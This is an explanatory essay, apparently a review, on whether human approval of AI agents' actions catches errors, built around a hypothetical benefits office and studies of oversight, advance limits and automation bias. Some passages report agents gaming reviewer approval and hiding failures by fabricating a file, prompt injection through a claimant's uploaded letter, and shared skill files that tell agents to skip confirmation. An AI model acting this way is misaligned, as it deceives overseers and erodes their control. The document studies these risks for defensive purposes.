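Cigna's process let doctors finish a review without opening the patient's file, even though much of what lawyers ask of a human decision was in place. The reviewers were qualified doctors. Many states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds, and regulators told Rucker and colleagues that they expected reviewers to examine patient records. Mistakes were unlikely to surface later, because the tests typically cost a few hundred dollars and, according to former employees, Cigna knew that many patients would pay instead of appealing.

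Cigna told ProPublica, which published the investigation, that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the company had created the process to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna has called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in court. The dispute is over the claims whose codes did not match. People who hold this second view could accept automatic approval, since a wrong approval costs the insurer some money and every claim the software pays is one fewer for a doctor to read.

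Six policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reports that he allowed some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) to proceed, given Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. He was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) said that PxDx is not an "algorithm" and that its decisions on these claims did not violate the federal law on employee benefit plans. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked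 the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people.

If the reporting is right, Cigna still had doctors sign denials but no longer had them review the cases. That doesn't show how many bad denials the same doctors would have caught if they had opened the files and had time to read them.

### Green's demand for proof

Green doubts that time and access would be enough. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that a person must have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

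1. People cannot reliably do what these policies require of them.
2. Because policymakers assume that people can, the policies make faulty systems look safe and move the blame for errors onto front-line staff.
3. An agency should therefore have to show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body should then approve or refuse.

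Green supports the opening premise by considering what each kind of policy would achieve if everyone obeyed it. Adding a token reviewer is enough to escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions. Policies that give people discretion achieve more, but people often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges who were free to ignore a risk score often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

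"Meaningful" involvement usually means that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. But the judges could already disagree. Explanations of a system's output sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. And people give extra weight to whatever a system highlights without noticing, which makes it hard for them to weigh everything else fairly. Green also sees a mismatch when an agency buys a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

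This premise is most convincing where the reviewer knows nothing that the system doesn't. A judge who reads the record behind a risk score can hardly tell whether the score is wrong. But a caseworker who opens a payslip and sees three months of back pay has a fact the agent never used. Such knowledge may partly explain why Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff took part. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His evidence therefore supports the claim that reviewers can't catch errors reliably better than the claim that they can't catch them at all. It also concerns single predictions, whereas an agent that takes twenty steps gives a reviewer more to check.

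Green's case that oversight rules lend legitimacy to bad systems rests largely on examples. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is what worried the court. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers got. When critics objected, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

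In Detroit, police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the technology's suppliers also blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, meaning people who take the blame for a failure that others did more to cause.

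Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not save some systems. If the objection to police facial recognition is that it extends surveillance, correcting its errors makes it a better tool for surveillance and makes opponents harder to hear. He would ban such uses outright. For the rest, he would match the division of labour to the decision and the system:

| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
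|---|---|---|
| **The system is trustworthy** | Software decides, mostly or alone | People decide, and use software only if tests show that it helps them |
| **The system is not trustworthy** | People decide, and use software only if tests show that it helps them | People decide alone |

He calls a system "trustworthy" if the agency has tested it openly on the task in question, to a standard that rises with the stakes. If people and software will share a decision, researchers would test the combination first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with practitioners. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring its use, for instance by looking for racial disparities in the decisions that staff override. He offers Cambridge, Massachusetts, as one model for public approval, since city departments there must publish a report and get the city council's approval before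 using surveillance technology.

The benefits office would have to divide its task according to how much discretion each part needs. Comparing a claimant's income with a limit needs little, but choosing between a suspension and a phone call needs much more. Before starting, the office would give its caseworkers a batch of cases with known errors, including the claimant with the back pay, and count how many errors they stopped with and without the agent's help. The office could use the agent to support caseworkers' decisions only if it improved them.

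AI agents make this kind of proof harder to provide. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers build agents to adapt to many tasks, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance, and that testing multi-step work is expensive. A trial of income matching shows little about what the agent will do when an employer's database is offline. The office could narrow the agent's task to one the office can test, or conclude that it cannot meet the burden yet. Either result would be acceptable under Green's argument, but not to a manager who wants the agent because it can handle unexpected situations.

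### What a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh approach the problem from the reviewer's chair. They trace the goal-plan-execution gap between request and result to errors in interpreting the goal, making a plan and carrying it out. They expect better agents to fail less often but never to close the gap, so someone has to be able to supervise them. That person needs four things:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and which controls exist.
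- **Observation** of its intermediate steps, assumptions and sources as well as its final output.
- **Control** over which tools and data it uses and which actions it may never take.
- **Intervention** in time to pause, redirect or undo its work.

Intervention depends on the other three. But in the systems they observed, developers concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. Judging by the reported facts, Cigna's process had the same imbalance. A doctor could presumably have declined to submit a denial, but the process didn't show him the patient's record, so he had no basis for declining.

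People can use these four things before, during or after the agent's work. Passi and Singh call the three practices steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing, and they studied the difficulties of each in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Auditing exposed the agent that let one fruit fly stand in for the whole group. Another error that the lead researcher described would be harder to see. It arises when an agent has to label each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg is planted on the ground or swinging through the air:

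1. Tracking software records where the tip of the leg is in every frame.
2. The agent turns those positions into speeds and smooths out the noise.
3. It labels the leg as swinging when the speed is above a cutoff and as planted when it is below.
4. It keeps only the frames in which a second file shows the fly walking, because a leg moves for other reasons when the fly is grooming.

Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, numbers them from one. If the agent passes data from one to the other without adjusting for this, every label can end up one frame away from the movement it describes, even though the code runs and the graph looks right.

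The researcher has a good quick check for this task, which is to plot the left and right front legs together. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if they don't alternate in the graph, something has already gone wrong. A one-frame shift can pass this check because the legs still alternate. To catch it, he has to know that the agent moved between the two languages and that doing so can cause this kind of error.

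Passi and Singh conclude that developers should show reviewers a few cues relevant to the task instead of a scrolling log of everything. In the benefits office, such a cue might be a note beside the mismatch, "one payment, about three times the usual amount", which would probably save the claimant with the back pay. But cues only help with failures that somebody has anticipated. For other failures, reviewers need records they can search afterwards. Passi and Singh warn against relying on the agent's own explanation of its reasoning, which can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

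People who steer an agent have to decide how much of the method to specify. The laboratory team argued about this when writing its agent's instructions. A sparse version gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A full version added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that the full version could "smuggle a solution", so that a passing result would reflect the scientists' work more than the agent's. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse version, but the full version cost more to run. A benefits manager faces the same choice in her daily work. If she tells the agent only to reduce overpayments, it has to guess how to treat back pay, bonuses and holiday pay. Listing every exception in advance would mean writing most of the rulebook herself, which is work she hoped the agent would save her.

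Because of these problems, Passi and Singh divide the duties between developers and deployers. Developers should let a reviewer click on any part of an output to see the steps behind it. They should also explain what each control does and show experts more detail than novices. Deployers should adopt an agent only if they obtain rights to logs and independent review. They should name the people who may halt the agent or revoke its credentials, and give those people paid time for the job. Teams and organisations also need their own checks, because one user may never see how an agent's output enters shared records.

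The fieldwork comes from a single laboratory, whose members examined agents after test runs rather than approving live actions. It doesn't measure how often such errors occur, but it does show that experts with good reason to check can miss a faulty method when the result seems right.

### Oversight that degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents put their users in a position much like that of a pilot asked to inspect the autopilot's code while flying. Users want to finish a task, but they must also judge whether each step towards it is accurate, safe and within bounds. Every approval prompt delays the caseworker in clearing his queue, so the more carefully he supervises the agent, the less he appears to get done.

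Mitchell and colleagues centrally argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When the caseworker decides cases himself, he practises reading payslips and noticing what doesn't fit. When he approves an agent's decisions, he gets less of that practice, yet he needs the same skill to catch the agent's errors. A better agent makes the problem worse, because he steps in less often and usually on the strangest cases. Bainbridge described this irony in 1983. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for the loss of skill comes from earlier automation and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

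They add a fear that is specific to systems that learn from their users:

1. A tired caseworker approves suspensions whose summaries sound confident.
2. The developer counts each approval as a success when training or evaluating the next version.
3. Training then favours short, confident summaries that are easy to skim.
4. Caseworkers find less to question in the next version and approve faster still.

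An agent that could predict what its reviewer would skip might leave its mistakes there, even if nobody intended this. Researchers call this kind of behavior reward hacking, in which an AI system learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to capture. Here the measure is the reviewer's approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not obtain.

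Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and it remains a hypothesis. Confirming it would require showing that a developer trained an agent on careless approvals and that its summaries became easier to approve without scrutiny as a result. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. That would weaken the loop because careless approvals would have less influence on training, though so would careful ones.

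Their remedies fall into six groups. The table gives one measure from each, with an application to the benefits office.

| Group | One measure | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's | The caseworker reads the payslip and enters "suspend" or "don't suspend" before the recommendation appears |
| Decision design | The agent presents related actions together | All suspensions from one employer appear on one screen, so a pattern of back pay stands out |
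| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors, called canaries | The back-pay case goes into the queue as a test |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | The caseworker decides cases by hand two days a month |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers move between tasks | After an hour of approvals he answers claimants' calls |
| Role design | Nobody reviews actions that benefit them | The reviewer has no savings target |

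Several of these measures can work even if the reviewer doesn't notice his attention slipping. Planted errors reveal inattention whether or not he feels tired, and changes of task happen on a schedule. Other measures have drawbacks. Some users dislike systems that stop them relying on AI too heavily, and monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that a manager could use for other purposes. Reviewers can also game the monitoring. For example, a caseworker who knows that his manager times each review can leave the file open without reading it.

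Mitchell and colleagues drew the list mostly from research on other kinds of automation and AI assistance, and devised a few of the measures themselves. The measures are best treated as candidates for testing. Green is sceptical of most such fixes, but even he considers it promising to ask people for a preliminary decision.

### Will the problem go away by itself?

Mitchell and colleagues consider three reasons why all this might be unnecessary. One is that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search result. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that keeps changing. That difference makes search a poor comparison. Their evidence that the harm has already begun is weaker. The personal accounts they cite include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post, and the brain-activity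 study they mention looked at people writing essays.

Adaptation may also depend on whether reviewers learn how their decisions turned out, which the debate about attention leaves out. Passi and Singh think users who repeatedly see an agent fail can learn where to expect the next failure. That could happen in the benefits office if the caseworker heard about every suspension a tribunal overturned. If the tribunal's decisions go to another department, he could approve the same mistake for years without learning from it.

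Other people expect better tools, such as clearer explanations, fuller records of the agent's reasoning and richer logs, to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their own remedies are tools. But an explanation still needs an alert reader, and it can raise confidence in a wrong answer. Their most persuasive reply is that no tool can shorten a shift or give an untrained reviewer expertise. Even a well-designed summary of each patient's history would have changed little for a Cigna doctor clearing fifty claims in ten seconds.

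The remaining objection is that developers will make agents so dependable that close human supervision becomes obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that laws require oversight now. The legal point shows that organisations must provide oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight will stay useful. Their stronger argument is that agents serve people whose wishes conflict. A claimant, a caseworker and a finance ministry want different things from a benefits agent, so even an agent that follows instructions perfectly has to follow one party's instructions over another's.

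They also argue that training agents on human preferences cannot replace oversight, because people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. That is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of quality. The argument is weaker against training that uses later facts, such as whether the office had to repay a claimant, because those facts do not depend on what a tired reviewer liked at the time.

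### Repairing the review or refusing the system

If the benefits office adopted all six groups of remedies, Passi and Singh would count that as progress, because they regard failure as a normal part of delegation that organisations have to manage. Green would still want to see test results, and would ask whether the office should use the agent for suspensions at all. His worry applies to the remedies themselves, because planted errors, rotation and a well-designed screen would help the office defend itself against critics even if the agent were enforcing a rule that treats claimants unfairly.

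But a test before adoption cannot settle whether human review works either. Caseworkers in a two-week trial know they are being watched, and they still have their skills from before the agent arrived. If supervision does weaken people's skills or attention, the damage would appear after months of routine approvals, when the trial's results have already been published. Green recognises part of this and calls for monitoring to continue after adoption. One way to do this would be to use the canaries, or planted errors, that Mitchell and colleagues propose. The office could compare how many its staff catch in the first month and in the twelfth.

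All of this leaves less time for the queue. If the caseworker spends one day in ten deciding cases by hand, and one case in twenty on the remaining days is a planted error, he reviews an average of about 34 of the agent's real suspensions a day instead of 40, and breaks or changes of task would lower that further. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. The office bought the agent to save caseworkers' time, and whoever approves the office's budget will want to know how much time it still saves.

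## The view that limits set in advance should replace most approvals

People who hold this view think the benefits office should decide in advance what its agent may do, enforce those limits in software, and ask a caseworker only when the answer is likely to change the outcome. They take seriously the budget holder's question of how much time the agent would still save if a caseworker had to approve every step. If the agent handles 200 cases a day and takes 20 steps on each, a caseworker who spent 20 seconds on each of the 4,000 steps would need about 22 hours.

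Much of this case comes from companies that sell or use agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns customers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent without bounds. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues from cost in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He cites the consultancy McKinsey's finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The figure covers one workflow and is reported second-hand by someone whose employer sells software to businesses, but it shows why a bank would want to know what each check achieves.

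The better argument for setting limits in advance is that it improves the quality of decisions. A limit in software holds as firmly on the 150th case as on the first, however tired the caseworker is. The people who set it can take a week to consult a lawyer and a claimants' group, publish the rule and let outsiders challenge it, which a caseworker cannot do before each approval. On this view, the office should think carefully when it grants authority, and keep the caseworker's time for cases that the rules cannot settle.

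### How an office limits an agent

Most of the tools come from ordinary computer security. A credential is the digital key that lets a program into another system, and the office can restrict it by scope and time. The office could issue the agent a credential that opens only the records of today's 200 claimants and expires at 6 p.m., instead of lending it a caseworker's login.

A cap limits how much an agent can do in total. The agent might have to stop after suspending 20 claimants in a day, or after withholding 10,000 euros. Caps help most when the agent is applying a faulty rule, because each suspension can look reasonable even when the total does not.

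A sandbox is an isolated workspace holding copies of the files the agent needs. The agent can draft 200 letters there without anyone receiving one. The sandbox also has to be isolated from the network, because an agent that can read wage records and reach the internet can send those records out.

Standing permissions cover routine work. AWS advises customers to tie each one to a specific command, form of request or resource, and to make sure it can be audited and withdrawn. "Send the standard payslip request to claimants in today's batch" would be specific enough, but "Send letters" would be too broad because it removes human oversight from a whole class of actions.

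The office then sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether it could undo them. It might arrive at something like this:

| Action | Can the office undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a payslip | No, but the data can stay inside the office | Some loss of privacy | The agent goes ahead, within its batch |
| Ask a claimant for a payslip | It can send a correction | Worry and a wasted reply | Standing permission |
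| Suspend a payment | It can repay the money, but not restore a lost flat | Missed rent | A caseworker approves |
| Start recovery from wages | Slowly | Debt | Two people approve |
| Delete a claimant's file | No | Lost evidence | The agent never has this power |

AWS's own starting point is stricter than this table. Under it, only read-only operations can proceed unattended, even low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders fall in a higher tier. An office that followed it would still have to approve many actions individually unless it also wrote standing permissions.

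AWS also tells customers to sort actions with fixed rules instead of a language model. A model that reads the same documents as the agent could be misled by text written to make a dangerous request look harmless. The rules can depend on circumstances as well as the type of action, so the hundredth suspension in an hour, or one at three in the morning, could go to a person even if the first did not.

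### One suspension, from request to refusal

The claimant with the back pay would pass through such a system like this:

1. The manager tells the agent to resolve the day's income mismatches. The system issues a key for those claimants' records, with no power to start recovery or close a file.
2. The agent opens the claimant's record and finds the mismatch. Nobody has to approve this, because reading the record is within the key's scope.
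3. The agent tries to order a commercial credit report. The key does not cover that supplier, so the system refuses and logs the attempt.
4. The agent proposes a suspension. A separate program, which the agent cannot alter, checks the request. The claimant is in the batch and the agent is under its daily cap, but a suspension needs a person, so the program holds it.
5. The caseworker receives the proposal with the payslip, six months of earlier wages and the date of the next payment. He sees the back pay and refuses.
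6. If he had gone home without answering, the program would have blocked the suspension and the claimant's money would have arrived as usual.
7. The manager notices three refusals of this kind in a week. She changes the rule so that a single unusually large wage payment leads to a request for the payslip instead of a proposed suspension.

With a cap of 20, the caseworker could spend up to 24 minutes on each proposed suspension. The other mismatches would wait or lead to a letter, so the cap would also delay some correct suspensions.

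The program in step 4 resembles a proposal for Singapore's banks. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime with a group of financial firms. It did so because agents increasingly act too fast for practical human oversight, according to Bernama's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, where the agent must declare the action and the system must authorise and assess it. Every action is therefore checked, but most need no human review. Pan would send people the suspected frauds, the rejected loans and the large transfers to new recipients. Baker McKenzie stresses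 that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so banks are not required to follow it.

### Whose authority an approval lends

Even an attentive caseworker can misjudge step 5 if the screen shows only "allow this action?" The agent might be using his authority, the manager's, or that of a shared account that can change anything in the database, so by clicking "yes" he could be letting it act with far more authority than he realises.

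Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how systems decide whether an agent may act. They argue that, besides checking for a valid key, the system has to establish whose authority the action uses, for which task, through which chain of delegation and within what limits. They arrange the parties in five layers: the person, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it gives work to, and the databases and other tools. In a well-built system, authority can only shrink as it passes down these layers.

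One failure they describe is the confused deputy, a program with wide powers that acts for someone who lacks them. Suppose an office doesn't allow a trainee to close files but does allow the trainee to use an agent that can. When the trainee asks the agent to close a file, each permission check passes separately, and the trainee gets around the office's rule.

Prompt injection can produce the same result from outside the office. Someone hides an instruction in a document, and an AI model follows it as if its user had written it. A claimant could upload a letter with a line telling the agent to mark her case as reviewed. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorisation, because the agent gives text from the bottom layer the authority of the top one. Reading is therefore less harmless than a simple list of risk tiers implies. An office that lets its agent read anything in the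 batch also needs a rule about what the agent may do after reading something a stranger wrote.

A more accurate prompt would state the authority as well as the action: "Suspend this claimant's payment from Friday, under the manager's instruction for today's batch, until a caseworker lifts it." The caseworker could then see that he was agreeing to a single suspension with no end date, and he might want to set one.

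Surapani and colleagues hold that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. This weakens the case for dropping approvals today, since many organisations would be relying on limits they have not fully built.

### When a review is worth its cost

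Supporters still have to decide which actions a person should review. They can compare the loss a review prevents with its cost. The figures below are invented.

Let p be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, L the loss from each harmful one, d the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. The share he lets through, 1 − d, is his miss rate. Without review, the average loss per action is p × L. With review it is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c. Review therefore pays when

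p × d × L > c

Suppose 2 per cent of proposed suspensions are wrong, each wrong one does 3,000 euros of harm, and a review takes twelve minutes at 50 euros an hour, or 10 euros. Without review, the average loss is 60 euros per suspension. A caseworker who catches half the errors saves an average of 30 euros per 10-euro review. One who mostly believes the agent and catches only 15 per cent saves 9 euros, so the office would do better to skip the review. To break even, a caseworker must catch about 17 per cent of the errors.

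The office can also lower p by using better matching software. It can lower L by giving claimants two weeks' notice before a suspension takes effect, so they have time to object while they are still being paid.

The formula leaves out harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. If he wrongly blocks 5 per cent of correct suspensions (his false block rate) and each wrongful block costs the office 100 euros in delay, the average benefit of a review falls by about 4.90 euros. The careful caseworker is still well worth his 10 euros, but the credulous one now saves only about 4 euros. For emergency food payments, a wrongful block could cost far more than 100 euros.

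It also treats each review separately, although reviews compete for the same person's time. Suppose four of the day's 200 suspensions are wrong. The caseworker can read all 200 for 2.4 minutes each and catch 15 per cent of the errors, or read 40 for twelve minutes each and catch half the errors among them. Reading all 200 catches 0.6 errors a day on average, while reading 40 at random catches 0.4. Reading 40 catches more only if the office's sorting puts more than 30 per cent of the wrong suspensions into his pile. If it puts three of the four there, he catches 1.5 on average.

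So asking for approval less often works only if the office can tell risky cases from routine ones. In the example, the sorting doesn't need to be very good, but it has to beat chance by a clear margin. The office can find out whether it does only by examining some of the cases it would otherwise leave unread.

### Checking partway through a long task

A similar trade-off arises within a single task. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of 12, it may have to redo everything that follows. But one participant in a study of this problem said that someone who has to check every step would rather do the job himself.

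Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on jobs such as booking travel and processing invoices. Most participants first checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

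From this, the researchers built a model that places checks so as to minimise the expected time to a correct result. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish is the sum of three parts:

- the time to confirm the result at step j;
- the chance that every step since i was right, multiplied by the shortest expected time to finish from j;
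- for each step m where the first error might have occurred, the chance that it did, multiplied by the time to inspect the steps up to m, correct the error, redo the work from m to j and then finish the task.

If each step succeeds with probability q, the chance that the first error comes at step m is q^(m−i−1) × (1 − q), because every earlier step must have been right. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the value of j that gives the shortest total time. Checks are closer together when the agent is unreliable or slow to redo its work, and further apart when checking takes a long time.

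Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents as they filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking at the points the model chose took an average of 229 seconds per task, against 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5 per cent. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred checking at the chosen points. People saved about 29 per cent of their time when the agent erred early and 2 per cent when it erred in the middle, but they took 4.5 per cent longer when it erred late.

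This supports choosing when to ask rather than asking less often. The better schedule was compared with a single check at the end, so it involved more interruptions. Six of each participant's seven runs also contained an error, and people would have less to gain from stopping if the agent rarely failed.

People were unreliable judges of when to check. Many thought filling a shopping cart was too trivial to need much checking, although the agents often failed at it. This favours scheduling checks based on records of actual errors.

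The model has a larger gap when applied to the benefits office. It counts only time, and it assumes that a person who checks a wrong result will see that it is wrong, in effect setting d at 100 per cent. In the researchers' first study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 runs. The model also assumes that the agent can redo bad work after some delay. That works for refilling a shopping cart, but correcting a benefits error later does not undo a claimant's missed rent payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems.

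### Letting an agent earn wider limits

The limits can change over time. Under graduated autonomy, an organisation starts with frequent approvals and relaxes them as the agent proves reliable. The benefits office might approve every suspension at first, later review them in batches, and eventually read only a sample while an automated reviewer, usually another AI model, checks the rest. It would tighten the limits again after a failure. Some actions would keep a human checkpoint throughout. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four kinds: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has marked as a boundary.

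It is hard to know how long a good record has to be. With the invented figures above and a reviewer who catches half the errors, review is no longer worthwhile once fewer than one suspension in 150 is wrong. If the office examines n cases and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below one in 150, it would therefore need about 450 correct suspensions in a row, or about eleven days' work at 40 a day.

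But that assumes the office knows they were correct. It only knows that they were approved by someone who misses half the errors, so it needs twice as many, about 900, to draw the same conclusion. If he misses more than he thinks, it needs even more. Some errors surface only when a tribunal overturns a suspension months later. And when the developer replaces the model behind the agent, the record describes a system that the office no longer uses.

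Zhou and colleagues' model could adjust similarly, by raising its estimate of the agent's accuracy after each success and spacing the checks further apart. They describe this possibility but kept accuracy fixed in their experiment, so their results do not show whether people reduce their checking at the right pace.

### What a claimant is owed

People who want a person to decide each consequential action object that expected loss is the wrong measure. If a credulous caseworker saves 9 euros for every 10 he costs, expected loss is lower when nobody reviews the decision to suspend the claimant with the back pay. She could fairly answer that saving one euro doesn't justify stopping her allowance.

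Raising L, the loss from a wrong suspension, would justify more reviews but would not answer the objection. A claimant whose income has risen is still owed an explanation and a chance to reply when the office suspends her. But her suspension is not an error, so it adds nothing to the sum, however high L is.

L also depends on whose losses the office counts. If it counts only its own, such as the paperwork for a correction, L might be 100 euros instead of 3,000. Even a perfect reviewer would then save only 2 euros per case, and the office would conclude that it should review nothing. Cigna had the same incentive if, as its former employees said, many patients paid instead of appealing.

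Supporters can answer that rights belong among the limits. The office would first set aside the decisions that require a person, then apply its calculation only to the rest. In the Business Times article, Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything. The office could also bar the agent from suspending any claimant until she has received a letter and had two weeks to explain herself to a caseworker. That would help many claimants more than approval by someone they never meet. But the claimant would have to catch the error herself, and the protection fails if she never sees the letter, as may have happened with Michigan's online questionnaires.

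The reply also narrows the disagreement. If the office decides that a person must judge every suspension, it is back to one caseworker handling 40 a day. Limits set in advance would spare him the lookups and routine letters, but they would not shorten the queue that the office bought the agent to clear.

### How limits loosen

The other objection is that limits rarely stay as tight as they were when first written. A manager adds a permission to clear a backlog, and nobody has a reason to remove it afterwards. Permissions can also combine to allow something nobody approved. If the office lets its agent read claim files, and separately lets it email employers to confirm wages, the agent can tell an employer which of his staff are on benefits. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such accumulation "aggregation bounds" and count them among the main unsolved problems in the field.

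Permission can also come from outside, through the "skills" that many agents load. These are reusable files of instructions for a type of task, which people share and copy online. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They looked for instructions that reduce human control, such as telling an agent to proceed without asking, and instructions that increase it. They labelled about 2,100 passages by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

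About 5.8 per cent of the skills (88,000) contained at least one instruction that loosened oversight, while 16.9 per cent contained one that tightened it. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1 per cent of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, rather than only in settings such as automated testing. The most common kinds switched off permission prompts, told the agent not to seek confirmation, or told it not to stop. When Sanko and Tian tested the software, it missed roughly four in ten loosening instructions, so they think 5.8 per cent is more likely too low than too high.

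These figures count what people have written in public files. They don't measure how often agents obeyed or show that any organisation's limits grew looser over time, but they do illustrate how an office could lose a check without deciding to. Suppose an employee installs a skill that formats letters, and a line near the end of the skill tells the agent to send them without asking. If the agent had been asking only because another instruction told it to, that line may be enough to make it stop asking. If a separate program holds every letter until someone releases it, the line has no effect unless the program offers a way to skip the check and the skill tells the agent to use it. The finding is therefore a stronger argument against limits that exist only as written instructions than against limits enforced by software.

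Permissions that accumulate inside the office need a different remedy. The office can give each one an expiry date, and AWS recommends that customers either refuse standing permissions for higher-risk actions or reconfirm them at set intervals. But each renewal is another approval prompt. A manager with sixty permissions to renew at the end of a quarter may click through the list as the caseworker does with his queue, and each careless approval could renew a power that affects thousands of claimants.

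## Do people stop harmful actions when asked to approve them?

The caseworker who clicks "approve" without reading and the manager who renews sixty permissions in one sitting have so far been hypothetical. How much real people behave like them matters to all three views. For example, those who want a person to decide each consequential action need that person to refuse the bad ones, and those who would replace most approvals with limits need to know how much protection they would give up. By the 1990s, psychologists were testing how people handle wrong advice from cockpit computers, and newer experiments have tested people who supervise AI agents. In several of these, people let through most of the planted errors, but the rates vary so much that the setting clearly matters.

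### A cockpit computer that was usually right

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, the student had to press the right button. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

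The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were always right. They warned the students with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong instructions. Each student then faced 100 events over eight flights. For six of the events, the aid gave no prompt, although the instruments showed the event. For another six, it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

Aviation Today (2000) reported that students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65 per cent of the time. That figure has no baseline, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

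The students could have caught every one of these mistakes by looking at the instruments, and they knew it. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82 per cent when it was about 94. So a general distrust of a system does not make someone check it at the moment it is wrong. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

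The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was right on 88 of them. That higher total is a success for many purposes, but an office employs a reviewer to catch the agent's mistakes, and students with the aid did worse than those without it on the events the aid got wrong.

### Experts, training and a second pair of eyes

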